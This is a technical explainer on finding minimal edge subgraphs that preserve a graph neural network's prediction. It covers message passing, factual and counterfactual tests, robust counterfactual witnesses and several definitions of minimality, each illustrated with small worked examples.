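# Minimal edge subgraphs that preserve a graph neural network's prediction: definitions, pruning methods and evaluation

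## How a graph neural network predicts, and what an edge explanation is

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data in which connections matter, such as citations between papers, friendships between people, or bonds between atoms. Its input is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges between them. It predicts a label for one node, or for the whole graph, by passing numerical messages along the edges. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, describes these networks as the default choice for such relational data. Their predictions are hard to explain because a single label can depend on hundreds or thousands of edges. One way to explain a prediction is to delete edges until only a small subgraph remains for which the model still makes the same prediction. There are many methods for finding such subgraphs, and He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining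 GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, note that comparisons between them have had mixed results.

### Message passing among five papers

Citation networks are a standard test case. Cora, one of the networks used in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016), has 2,708 papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each paper's node features are 1,433 numbers recording the words in it, and each paper belongs to one of seven subject classes. The model trains on the labels of only 20 papers per class and predicts the labels of the others.

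A made-up network of five papers shows how a graph neural network makes a prediction. Each paper's features are its counts of two words, and the task is to predict whether paper T is about neural networks or genetic algorithms.

| Paper | "neuron" | "chromosome" | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (the target) | 1 | 1 | A, B |
| A | 3 | 0 | T, C |
| B | 0 | 1 | T, D |
| C | 2 | 0 | A, D |
| D | 0 | 2 | B, C |

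T's own words are not enough to classify it. Suppose that in each round every paper adds its neighbours' numbers to its own. After one round T holds (4, 2), A holds (6, 1) and B holds (1, 4). In the second round T adds these together and gets (11, 7). The first number is larger, so the prediction is "neural networks". T has no edge to C or D, but their words still affect its numbers through A and B.

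Each round is one layer of the network. A real layer also contains learned weights, and Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write it in general form as

$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\right), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}^{(k)}\left(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\right).$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is node $v$'s vector after layer $k$, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is its original feature vector. After the last layer, a classifier turns the target's vector into a probability for each class and predicts the most probable class.

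### Three ways to weight a message

The common architectures differ mostly in how much each neighbour's message counts. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, takes a plain sum:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\, h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big).$$

MLP is a small ordinary neural network, and $\epsilon$ is a number that sets how much extra weight the node's own vector gets. The five-paper example uses this formula with $\epsilon = 0$ and no MLP.

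Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) divides each message by the degrees of the nodes at both ends. For a single node, their rule comes to

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v \tilde d_u}}\, W^{(k)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big),$$

where $\tilde d$ is a node's number of neighbours plus one, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. A paper with a hundred links therefore sends a weaker message along each of them than a paper with two. Xu and colleagues describe GCN as taking a mean over the neighbourhood, which is close but loses a detail: a mean divides by the receiver's degree only, while Kipf and Welling's rule also involves the sender's.

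The graph attention network (GAT) learns its weights. As Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, define it, a small learned function looks at the vectors of receiver $v$ and sender $u$ and produces a score $e_{vu}$. A softmax then turns the scores into coefficients that sum to one over the receiver's neighbourhood (which again includes $v$ itself):

$$\alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp(e_{vu})}{\sum_{w \in \mathcal{N}(v) \cup \{v\}} \exp(e_{vw})}, \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v) \cup \{v\}} \alpha_{vu} W^{(k)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big).$$

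*Learnable Graph Convolutional Attention Networks* (2022) covers GCN and GAT with one layer formula and changes only how the coefficients are computed. In both, deleting an edge can change the coefficients on the remaining edges. A GCN coefficient depends on how many edges each end has, while a GAT coefficient depends on the features at both ends and on the receiving node's other neighbours, because the coefficients over a node's neighbours sum to one. GIN has no such coefficients.

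### Labels for nodes and labels for graphs

Predicting T's subject is a node classification task, in which the data consist of one graph and each node has a label. In graph classification, the data consist of many graphs, each with a single label. The layers work the same way, but a readout function, such as a sum, then pools all the node vectors into one vector for the graph, which the classifier uses to make its prediction.

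Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) tested their explanation method, GNNExplainer, on two collections of this second kind. One holds 4,337 molecules, each labeled by whether it causes mutations in a bacterium. The other holds 2,000 Reddit threads, in which nodes are users, edges are replies, and the label separates question-and-answer threads from general discussions. Below, "the target" means the node or graph that the prediction is about.

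### Which edges can reach the target

A model with two layers passes messages for two rounds, so nothing more than two hops away can influence a node's predicted label. The nodes and edges whose messages can reach the target node within the available layers form its computation graph. Ying and colleagues built their method on the observation that this graph and its node features contain everything the trained model uses for the prediction, so the search for an explanation can be limited to them.

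He and Mishne define the computation graph exactly. They treat every undirected link as two directed edges because it carries messages in both directions. In a network with $L$ layers, the message from $i$ to $j$ in layer $\ell$ belongs to the computation graph if $j$ is at most $L - \ell$ hops from the target. This condition is loosest in the first layer, so an edge can affect the prediction only if its receiving end is within $L - 1$ hops of the target.

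With two layers, an edge's receiver must therefore be the target or one of its neighbours. The example's five links make ten directed edges, and six of them meet this condition: A→T, B→T, T→A, T→B, C→A and D→B. The link between C and D fails in both directions, even though both papers are two hops from T. In the first round, messages from C and B change D's vector from (0, 2) to (2, 3), but that change would need two more rounds to reach T, and only one is left. The only information from D that reaches T is its original vector, (0, 2), which B received in the first round. A→C and B→D fail for the same reason, although the opposite directions of those links meet the condition.

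Some edges, such as A→T, carry a message in both rounds. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) notes that these repeats appear as separate branches when one unrolls the computation into a tree. A method can score each copy separately, layer by layer, but an explanation in terms of the input graph treats the copies as one edge, which it either includes or leaves out.

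Early explanation methods treated every edge among the nodes within $L$ hops as a candidate, including edges like C–D. In *GNNShap*, Akkas (2024) measured how many of these candidates are unnecessary for two-layer models. Dropping the edges that cannot reach the target cuts the average number of directed edges from 124 to 46 on Cora, and from 7,374 to 948 on a network of Facebook pages joined by mutual likes. Any subset of the candidates could be the explanation, so going from 124 edges to 46 cuts the number of possible explanations from about $2 \times 10^{37}$ to about $7 \times 10^{13}$. That is still far too many to try one by one.

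Dropping these edges leaves the output unchanged, provided the coefficients on the remaining edges stay the same. This condition holds for GIN, which has no coefficients, and for GAT, which computes them from the receiver's own neighbourhood. It can fail for GCN, whose coefficients also depend on the sender's degree. In the example, the message from C to A has a coefficient of 1/3. Deleting the C–D link and recomputing the degrees raises this coefficient to about 0.41, which can change T's output even though no message sent over C–D reaches T.

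In graph classification, no edge can be dropped for being too far away, because the readout uses every node. Ying and colleagues add that an explanation of a graph's label need not be connected, whereas in an explanation of a node's label, a kept edge is useless unless a path of kept edges leads from it to the target node.

### The task

Given a trained model with fixed weights, one target and the class the model predicts for it, the problem is to find a small set of edges from the computation graph that accounts for the prediction. This set is called the explanation subgraph.

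In the example, if we keep only the link between T and A, both papers have (4, 1) after one round and T has (8, 2) after two. The prediction is still "neural networks", so T–A is an acceptable answer. If we keep only the link between T and B, T ends with (2, 4), which is the other class, so T–B is not acceptable.

Some methods return a set of edges directly. More often, according to Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a method gives every edge an importance score and keeps the edges above a threshold. The scores often come from an edge mask, which assigns each edge a number, usually between 0 and 1, that scales the edge's message or weight. A mask of only zeros and ones picks out a subgraph. Intermediate values let an algorithm adjust the mask gradually, as GNNExplainer does, but they don't by themselves determine which edges belong to the subgraph.

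A GAT's attention coefficients seem inadequate as an explanation of its predictions. Veličković and colleagues suggested that analysing them might help with interpretability, but Ying and colleagues raised an objection that seems decisive to me. An edge has the same coefficient whichever node's label is in question, even though it can be essential for one label and irrelevant to another.

### Two neighbouring problems

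People also delete edges from graphs to save computation, and they use nearly the same terms (pruning, sparsification, importance scores). *A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Reduction* (2024) describes graph sparsification as approximating a graph by keeping only some of its edges and its vital nodes. This produces one sparser graph that is used for every prediction.

*Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (Akkas, 2025) shows how close the two problems are. The method first scores the edges separately for each node's prediction, as an explainer would. It then averages each edge's scores over all the nodes that use it and deletes the edges with the lowest averages. On Cora, with a GCN, removing 80% of the edges this way lowered accuracy by less than 2% and reduced the arithmetic needed for message passing by 64%.

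That is a good result for thinning, but it is little evidence about the prediction for any single paper. An edge that decides one prediction and is useless for fifty others is of little use on average, so thinning may well remove it. Accuracy is also the wrong measure for an explanation, since it compares predictions with the true labels. If deleting edges turns a wrong prediction into a right one, that improves a thinned graph, but an explanation subgraph that does the same has failed, because it was meant to explain the wrong prediction.

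The other related approach is a model that selects its own edges, which *Graph Learning* (2025) calls self-explanatory learning. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) write such a model as $g(G) = f(q(G))$, where an extractor $q$ picks a subgraph and a classifier $f$ makes a prediction from it. Both parts are present from the start of training, so the classifier learns to work with the extracted subgraphs. This approach is not available when someone wants to explain a particular prediction from a finished model that was trained on full graphs.

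### What the edges are good for, and what they leave out

Ying and colleagues list the usual reasons for wanting an explanation: trust in the model, transparency where decisions raise questions of fairness or privacy, and catching systematic mistakes before the model is used. Akkas's sparsification paper gives a concrete example of the last. For paper 60 in the Cora citation dataset, the most influential edge comes from paper 37, and removing that edge improves the model's performance. Someone debugging the model would want to know about this edge, which a list of paper 60's citations would not single out.

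Above all, the list of edges leaves out the node features. He and Mishne explicitly set these aside and treat them all as equally important. In the five-paper example, if we swap A's word counts, so that A has three uses of "chromosome" and none of "neuron", the full graph gives T the numbers (5, 13) and the prediction flips to "genetic algorithms". The link T–A on its own gives (2, 8), so it preserves this prediction too. The same edge therefore explains both predictions, and the list of edges doesn't show that the difference between them comes entirely from A's words.

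The features can also make edges unnecessary. If T itself used "neuron" nine times and "chromosome" never, the model would predict "neural networks" without any edges, and the smallest explanation subgraph would be empty. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer network that used only the features scored 56%, against 80% for a two-layer GCN, which suggests that many papers can be classified from their words alone. The features-only network was trained separately, so its score doesn't show how often a GCN would keep its prediction after losing its edges.

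Some explainers, including GNNExplainer, produce a second mask for the features. An explainer can be good at finding the right features but worse at finding the right edges, or the reverse. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scores explainers on the two separately. For node classification, GNNExplainer gets 0.90 for the pertinence of its features and 0.54 for that of its edges, while Deconvolution, an older gradient-based method, gets 0.58 for features and 0.84 for edges.

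## When a subgraph counts as preserving a prediction

In the five-paper example, the link T–A alone gives T the numbers (8, 2) and the full graph gives (11, 7), but the predicted class is the same. Whether T–A preserves the prediction therefore depends on whether "the prediction" means the class, its probability, or everything the model outputs.

### Class, probability and full output

The most common test looks only at the class. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, treat it as the condition for a factual explanation. For edges alone, it comes to

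$$\arg\max_{c} P(c \mid A \odot M, X) = \hat{y}.$$

Here $A$ is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every pair of linked nodes, and $X$ holds the node features. The edge mask $M$ has a 1 for each kept edge and a 0 for each removed edge, so $A \odot M$ contains only the kept edges. The class the model predicts from the full graph is $\hat{y}$.

A subgraph can pass this test and still lose most of the model's confidence. Suppose a two-class model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 on the full graph and 0.52 on the subgraph. The class is the same, but the odds in its favour have fallen from 9 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1. A limit on how far the probability may move would catch this case, though it has gaps of its own:

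| Output on full graph | Output on subgraph | Same class? | Class probability within 0.05? | Divergence between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.10) | (0.52, 0.48) | yes | no | 0.34 |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | no | yes | 0.0008 |
| (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) | (0.60, 0.01, 0.39) | yes | yes | 1.39 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical outputs and grows as they differ more. In the bottom row, the predicted class and its probability stay the same, but the runner-up changes. This matters to anyone who wants to know why the model chose the predicted class over the runner-up.

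Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, compare full outputs and accept any divergence below a tolerance $\beta$. They don't require exact equality because a network's output varies smoothly with its input, so even a small change to the graph will usually shift the output a little. However, the explanation can change with the choice of $\beta$.

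The probability can also go up. If a softmax converts T's numbers into probabilities, the full graph gives "neural networks" a probability of 0.982 and T–A alone gives it 0.998. A rule that forbids any change larger than 0.01 would reject T–A because of this 0.016 increase, while a rule that forbids only drops would accept it.

Any test of preservation has to be run on the final subgraph. A mask of intermediate values may preserve the predicted class, but the class can change when a threshold turns the mask into a short list of edges. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) measured this on a synthetic graph with 80 five-node "houses" attached to it, where the model predicts each node's position in its house. Applying the threshold changed the predicted class for 19% of GNNExplainer's subgraphs and 18% of those from PGExplainer, another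 mask-based method. For nodes at the top of a house, the figure for GNNExplainer was 66%. An explainer can avoid this by running the model once more on the final subgraph and moving on to the next candidate if the class has changed.

### The model's prediction and the true label

*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes explanations of the "phenomenon", which target the true label, from explanations of the "model", which target the predicted label. These targets differ only when the model is wrong, and in that case only an explanation of the model preserves the prediction.

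Amara and colleagues scored explainers separately on correct and wrong predictions across five real datasets, and most explainers did worse on the wrong ones. An explainer's average score therefore depends partly on the model's accuracy, and scoring both kinds of prediction together hides this.

A similar confusion arises with synthetic data, where researchers plant a pattern and treat it as the true explanation, although the model may need only part of it. For one type of node in the house graph, Himmelhuber and colleagues found that the square alone, the triangle alone and the full house each gave the correct class in nearly all cases. An explainer that returned only the triangle would have preserved the prediction with fewer edges, but it would have scored lower for omitting the rest of the planted house.

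### Subgraphs whose removal changes the prediction

One can also delete the explanation subgraph and keep everything else. The subgraph is counterfactual if this changes the predicted class:

$$\arg\max_{c} P(c \mid A - A \odot M, X) \neq \hat{y}.$$

Tan and colleagues describe factual subgraphs as sufficient and counterfactual ones as necessary, using the example of a molecule that a model predicts to cause mutations. The known cause is a nitrobenzene group. A factual subgraph can contain this group plus irrelevant carbon rings, since the extra edges don't change the predicted class. A counterfactual subgraph can be just three edges whose removal breaks the group, which show only part of the cause.

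The difference between the two tests is clearest when a prediction has more than one source of support. For example, a new target, P, has two chains of links, P–Q–S and P–R–U. P uses "chromosome" once, S and U each use "neuron" four times, and Q and R use neither word. With the same two rounds of addition as before, the full graph gives P the numbers (8, 3), so the model predicts "neural networks".

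| Edges in the subgraph | Subgraph alone | Graph without the subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| P–Q, Q–S | (4, 2), neural | (4, 2), neural |
| P–Q, P–R | (0, 3), genetic | (0, 1), genetic |
| P–Q, Q–S, P–R | (4, 3), neural | (0, 1), genetic |

Either chain alone preserves the prediction, but removing only one doesn't change it because the other remains. Flipping the class requires cutting both chains. Removing the links P–Q and P–R does this, but those two links don't preserve the prediction on their own because they carry no information from S or U. Adding Q–S gives a subgraph that preserves the prediction when kept and flips it when removed.

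Azzolin and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that outputs "yes" if a graph contains any edge. Any single edge preserves that prediction, but a counterfactual subgraph has to contain every edge. Something similar may happen in real data. When Amara and colleagues limited explanations to ten edges on ten real datasets, most methods found nearly sufficient subgraphs, but only three of the twelve scored above 0.6 out of 1 for necessity in any setting.

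A sufficient subgraph may also reveal little about how the model decided. Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a task in which the model predicts whether a graph has more black edges than blue ones. A single black edge is enough to preserve the answer "yes", but the model counted all the black and blue edges. An exhaustive search for the smallest preserving set recovered only 16.7% of the edges that mattered.

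Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, combine both tests in one number: the probability that the prediction holds with the explanation and fails without it. They use a probability because an explanation can be absent in many ways, of which deleting all its edges is only one. The joint probability is hard to compute, so they maximise a lower bound,

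$$\max\{0,\; P(\text{fails without}) + P(\text{holds with}) - 1\}.$$

With values of 0.8 and 0.9, the joint probability is at least 0.7. With 0.4 and 0.6, the lower bound is zero, which is uninformative. The bound is exact under monotonicity, which rules out cases where the prediction fails with the explanation and holds without it. Edges that push towards the other class can violate monotonicity.

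Sometimes no counterfactual subgraph exists. In an example from *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a lender's model approves applicants with an income above 5 and more than three links in a network. Alice has an income of 6 and three links, so the model rejects her. Deleting links can't reverse this, but adding one can. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) also allows changes to node features, and *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares methods that can add edges as well as remove them. Adding an edge can show what would have changed the prediction, but the added edge isn't in any subgraph of the input.

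### Robust witnesses

Both tests use only one version of the graph, and the same subgraph might fail if the rest of the graph were slightly different. *Zorro* (2021) notes that an explanation can score well on validity but poorly on stability. Tests of sufficiency therefore differ in how they change the rest of the graph. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that delete it entirely, delete edges from it at random, or replace it with the corresponding part of another graph. *BAGEL* (2022) averages over all possible settings of the features outside the explanation.

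An average can hide a rare failure. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, instead require the explanation to survive every small change. They define three kinds of witness for a prediction $M(v, G) = l$, where $M$ is the model, $v$ the target node, $G$ the graph and $l$ the predicted class:

- A **factual witness** is a subgraph $G_w$ with $M(v, G_w) = l$.
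- A **counterfactual witness** is a factual witness that also satisfies $M(v, G \setminus G_w) \neq l$. It therefore has to pass both of the tests above, unlike a counterfactual subgraph in the usual sense.
- A **$k$-robust counterfactual witness** remains a counterfactual witness for the same class after any change to at most $k$ node pairs outside $G_w$. A change deletes an existing edge or inserts a new one.

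Prime implicant explanations also have to hold for many versions of the graph, but those versions contain only edges from the original input. Robust witnesses also have to hold when new edges are added.

In the two-chain example, the subgraph P–Q, Q–S, P–R is a counterfactual witness. It survives any single deletion, because the only edge outside it is R–U, and deleting that edge changes neither test's result. It doesn't survive the insertion of an edge between P and U, because P's numbers in the graph without the witness are then (8, 2) and its class returns to "neural networks". The subgraph is therefore not 1-robust under the full definition, though it would be if only deletions counted. Qiu and colleagues' experiments mainly use deletions.

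Qiu and colleagues also set aside two trivial witnesses. One is the target node by itself, which counts because they stipulate that $M(v, v) = l$. A real network may classify the isolated node differently. For example, P without any links has the numbers (0, 1), which is the wrong class. The other is the whole graph, which necessarily preserves the prediction. They count it as robust because nothing is left outside it to change, although this fits poorly with a definition that allows new edges between existing nodes. Neither witness is informative, so a useful one must have at least one edge and be smaller than $G$.

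*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) measures a weaker kind of stability. It runs the explainer again on a noisy copy of the graph and divides the number of edge changes in both explanations by the number in either. If each explanation has four changes and they share three, the score is 3/5. A high score shows that the explanations are similar, but it doesn't guarantee that the original one still works.

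### How hard it is to check and find a witness

Checking a factual witness takes one run of the model on the subgraph, and checking a counterfactual witness takes one more run on the rest of the graph. Both checks take polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the graph's size.

Robustness is much harder to check because a single bad combination of changes can disprove it. With 1,000 node pairs outside the witness and $k = 5$, there are about 8 trillion combinations of exactly five changes. Qiu and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof builds on the known hard problem of choosing which $k$ links to add to a web page to maximize its PageRank, a measure of the page's importance.

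Finding a robust witness is co-NP-hard in general. A direct search would have to test each possible subgraph against the possible changes.

There is an easier case. APPNP is a type of graph neural network that first scores every node from its own features and then averages the scores, giving more weight to nodes that a random walk from the target often visits. The lead of class $l$ over another class $c$ is

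$$m_{l,c}(v) = \pi(v)^\top (Z_l - Z_c),$$

where $\pi(v)$ holds the weights and $Z_l$ and $Z_c$ hold all the nodes' scores for the two classes. If changes may affect at most $b$ node pairs at any one node, as well as at most $k$ in total, a greedy algorithm can look for the changes that reduce this lead the most. It picks up to $b$ of the most damaging changes at each node, recomputes the scores and repeats. If the result contains more than $k$ changes, the algorithm rejects the witness, so it sometimes rejects a valid one.

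With this shortcut, the algorithm only checks whether the disturbed graph, with the witness still in it, keeps its class once the original witness has passed both basic tests. The proof assumes that removing the witness still changes the class after a disturbance. This assumption can fail, at least in the simple summing model. After the link P–U is inserted, the full graph keeps its class, but removing the witness no longer changes it.

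### Growing a witness instead of pruning to one

Qiu and colleagues' search algorithm, RoboGExp, can look for one witness that works for several target nodes at once. It expands a subgraph and verifies it in turn:

1. Start with the target nodes and no edges.
2. Take a target that the current subgraph doesn't yet explain.
3. Go through the node pairs outside the subgraph and estimate which changes would do most to overturn the target's predicted class.
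4. Add those pairs to the subgraph. Disturbances can't touch anything inside it, so this protects them.
5. Check that the enlarged subgraph is factual, counterfactual and robust.
6. If it passes, go on to the next target. If the search finds no useful witness, return the whole graph.

In the worked example, the algorithm already has a witness for one atom in a molecule and needs to extend it to a second, with $k = 2$ and $b = 1$. It considers two pairs of bonds. One pair fails the check because it isn't connected to any structure that causes mutations. The other passes because it reaches the carbon atom of an aldehyde group, which causes mutations.

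Most methods for finding small explanations start from the full graph and delete edges. Growing a subgraph by adding edges suits robust witnesses better because a search for damaging changes also shows what to add next, whereas in a pruning search it would show only that some deletion had removed too much. Growing also takes fewer steps when the witness is small. For 20 papers in the CiteSeer citation network, which has 9,104 edges, the witness had 66 nodes and edges in total.

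The algorithm never removes edges that later additions have made unnecessary, so its witnesses can be larger than they need to be. Qiu and colleagues leave finding the smallest witnesses to future work.

### When no edge is needed

The smallest explanation contains no edges when a node's own features are enough for the model to predict its class, and this may be common. Faber, Lu and Wattenhofer (2021), in *Should Graph Neural Networks Use Features, Edges, Or Both?*, trained a network 100 times without edges and counted a node as solved if the network classified it correctly significantly more often than chance. This network solved 58.6% of nodes in the citation network Cora and 69.3% in PubMed, another citation network. In a computer science co-authorship network, it solved 92.4%, while the best graph neural network solved 93.3%.

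Like the earlier features-only score for papers, these figures come from a separately trained network, so they don't show how often an explanation should be empty. They also measure accuracy rather than agreement between the two models. One can easily check a particular model directly by deleting every edge, running the model once, and comparing each node's class with the original prediction.

An empty explanation is a correct finding if the question is which edges the model needs to reach this class. Returning a few edges anyway would suggest that the model depended on them. But the empty set can preserve a prediction for quite different reasons:

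- **The features decide.** The paper with nine uses of "neuron" is such a case.
- **The class is a default.** *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a model that predicts class 0 unless it finds a certain pattern, which means class 1. No subgraph supports class 0, because the model never looks for evidence of it.
- **The reason is a missing edge.** Alice's rejection survives the deletion of all her links, since the model rejected her for having too few.

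Azzolin and colleagues' 2025 paper gives a similar example of a missing edge. A classifier answers "yes" only if every node has a link. Given three nodes, two of which are linked, it answers "no" because the third is isolated. But it also answers "no" when given any one of the three nodes alone, so the smallest explanation may be one of the linked nodes, which did not cause the original answer.

Further tests can help distinguish these cases. If changing the target's features changes the predicted class even with no edges present, the features matter. If adding an edge changes the class, the absence of that edge was part of the reason for the prediction.

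An empty edge set can also preserve the predicted class while the probability drops sharply. If removing all of a target's edges lowers the probability of its predicted class from 0.90 to 0.52, the class stays the same, but the model is much less confident. An explainer should report both the unchanged class and the drop in probability.

Many explainers can't return an empty subgraph, even when the prediction needs no edges. A method that always returns ten edges will still return ten, and they may well pass the class test because any edges would. If no deletion can change a target's class, the target has no useful counterfactual witness, so RoboGExp falls back on returning the whole graph.

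## What makes a preserving subgraph minimal

In the five-paper example, the link T–A preserves the prediction on its own. Nothing smaller does, because without any links T has the numbers (1, 1) and the classes tie. T–A is also stable, meaning that the prediction stays "neural networks" whichever of the other links one puts back. In other models, a preserving subgraph can contain no unnecessary edge and still not be the smallest, and the smallest one can stop preserving the prediction when some of the original edges are put back.

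### Four meanings of "minimal"

- **Smallest:** no other preserving subgraph has fewer edges.
- **Subset-minimal:** the subgraph preserves the prediction, and none of its proper subsets does.
- **Minimal under single deletions:** the subgraph preserves the prediction, but deleting any one of its edges changes the class.
- **Prime implicant explanation:** the subgraph keeps the prediction whichever other edges of the input one adds back, and none of its proper subsets does so.

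*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) points out that a smallest explanation is always subset-minimal, since a preserving proper subset would be smaller. A subset-minimal subgraph also passes the single-deletion test, because deleting one edge leaves a proper subset. However, a subset-minimal subgraph is not always a smallest one, and a subgraph that passes the single-deletion test is not always subset-minimal.

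Three small models show the differences. Each is a one-layer GIN whose target node has all-zero features, and each edge connects the target to a different neighbour. Neighbour i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The summed message is therefore a binary vector showing which edges are present, and the MLP can compute a score from it.

**Example A.** A model's score for a label increases by 3 if edges p and q are both present, and by 4 if r, s and t are all present. The model predicts the label when the score is at least 3. The full graph scores 7, {p, q} scores 3 and {r, s, t} scores 4. Removing any edge from either of these two subgraphs changes the prediction, so both are subset-minimal, but only {p, q} is smallest. Since {r, s, t} scores higher, the smallest subgraph doesn't necessarily give the most confident prediction. A search that deletes edges can end at either subgraph.

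**Example B.** Edges a, b and c contribute +1, −2 and +2 to a total, and the label holds when the total is above 0. The full graph and {a} both total 1, so both keep the label. Adding b to {a} lowers the total to −1 and loses the label, and then adding c restores it. The only prime implicant explanation is {a, c}, which keeps the label with or without b. {a} is a shorter explanation, but it doesn't show that a and c are both needed to outweigh b.

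**Example C.** The model predicts the original label when edges x and y are both present or both absent, as can happen when their messages cancel. Deleting either edge alone changes the label, but deleting both restores it. The two-edge graph therefore passes the single-deletion test, even though the model predicts the same label with no edges.

| Example | Smallest | Subset-minimal | Minimal under single deletions | Prime implicant |
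|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {p, q} | {p, q}, {r, s, t} | {p, q}, {r, s, t} | {p, q}, {r, s, t} |
| B | {a}, {c} | {a}, {c} | {a}, {c} | {a, c} |
| C | empty | empty | empty, {x, y} | {x, y} |

In B and C, the prime implicant explanation is subset-minimal only among subgraphs that meet its stricter condition, not among all preserving subgraphs.

### Keeping the prediction when other edges return

Azzolin and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on self-explainable networks, define a prime implicant explanation for a classifier $g$ and a graph $G$ as a subgraph $R$ that meets three conditions:

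1. $R \subseteq G$.
2. $g(R') = g(G)$ for every $R'$ with $R \subseteq R' \subseteq G$.
3. No proper subset of $R$ satisfies conditions 1 and 2.

They compare this with the smallest preserving subgraph, which they call a "trivial explanation". Their main positive result covers classifiers that detect a pattern, meaning those that can be written as "there exist nodes $x_1, \dots, x_k$ such that…", with no "for all". If such a classifier outputs "yes", every smallest preserving subgraph is also a prime implicant explanation. The argument is that adding the rest of the graph can't remove the nodes that form the pattern.

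For edge deletions, this argument also requires that the pattern not depend on an edge being absent. Suppose the classifier outputs "yes" when a node has two neighbours with no edge between them. The input is a triangle of nodes 1, 2 and 3, with a fourth node attached to node 3. The output is "yes" because nodes 1 and 4 are both neighbours of 3 and have no edge between them. Edges 1–2 and 2–3 alone also give "yes", and no single edge does. Restoring edge 1–3 gives the triangle alone, and the output becomes "no". The theorem holds if every subgraph keeps all the original edges among its nodes. It also holds for edge deletions if the pattern consists only of edges that must be present, such as a star or a ring.

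For other classifiers, smallest and prime implicant explanations can differ considerably. Azzolin and colleagues compare the classifiers "the graph contains an edge" and "every node has an edge". On a triangle, a single edge with its two end nodes is a smallest explanation for either classifier, so smallest explanations don't distinguish the two. Prime implicant explanations do, because adding the third node back without its edges changes the second classifier's prediction. Its explanation must therefore contain two edges that together touch all three nodes.

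That extra information can make the explanation very long. For a graph of 1,000 nodes, a prime implicant explanation of "every node has an edge" contains at least 500 edges, since each edge touches only two nodes.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that deleting edges from a given set can change a prediction exactly when the set shares at least one edge with every prime implicant explanation. In example A, deleting p and r changes the class because it breaks both groups, while deleting p and q leaves one group intact and the class unchanged. For the earlier target P, each of the two chains is a prime implicant explanation, so changing the prediction requires deleting at least one edge from each chain.

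### What deleting one edge at a time can prove

For a subgraph of ten edges, the single-deletion test takes ten runs of the model, while checking every proper subset takes 1,023. If adding edges to a preserving subgraph never changes the prediction, passing the single-deletion test is also enough to prove subset-minimality.

To prove this, let $S$ be a preserving subgraph that passes the test, and suppose that some proper subset $S'$ also preserves the prediction. Some edge $e$ is in $S$ but not in $S'$, so $S'$ is contained in $S \setminus \{e\}$. Adding edges to $S'$ until it becomes $S \setminus \{e\}$ can't destroy preservation, so $S \setminus \{e\}$ also preserves the prediction. But $S$ passed the test, so deleting $e$ changes the class. This is a contradiction, so no such $S'$ exists.

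Under the same condition, every subset-minimal subgraph is also a prime implicant explanation, because all subgraphs containing it preserve the prediction. Three of the four notions then coincide. The smallest subgraph remains a separate notion, since example A meets the condition but has a subset-minimal subgraph that isn't smallest.

Examples B and C violate the condition, and a graph neural network can violate it whenever some edges carry evidence for another class. Bassan and colleagues consider a more general measure, the probability that a prediction stays the same when the inputs outside the explanation vary. For a single prediction, adding an input to the explanation can lower this probability, so deleting inputs one at a time may stop at a set that isn't subset-minimal. The probability averaged over all inputs to the model never falls as the explanation grows, but it describes the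 model's general behaviour rather than one prediction.

The gap between the two tests appears in ATEX-CF, the method that explains predictions by adding and deleting edges. Zhang and colleagues call a set of edits minimal if no proper subset of it changes the class. Their pruning step, however, removes one edit at a time and stops when removing any single edit would undo the class change, so a smaller set may still exist. Testing all pairs as well would catch cases like example C, but it would take 45 more runs for ten edges and would still miss cases in which three edges must be removed together.

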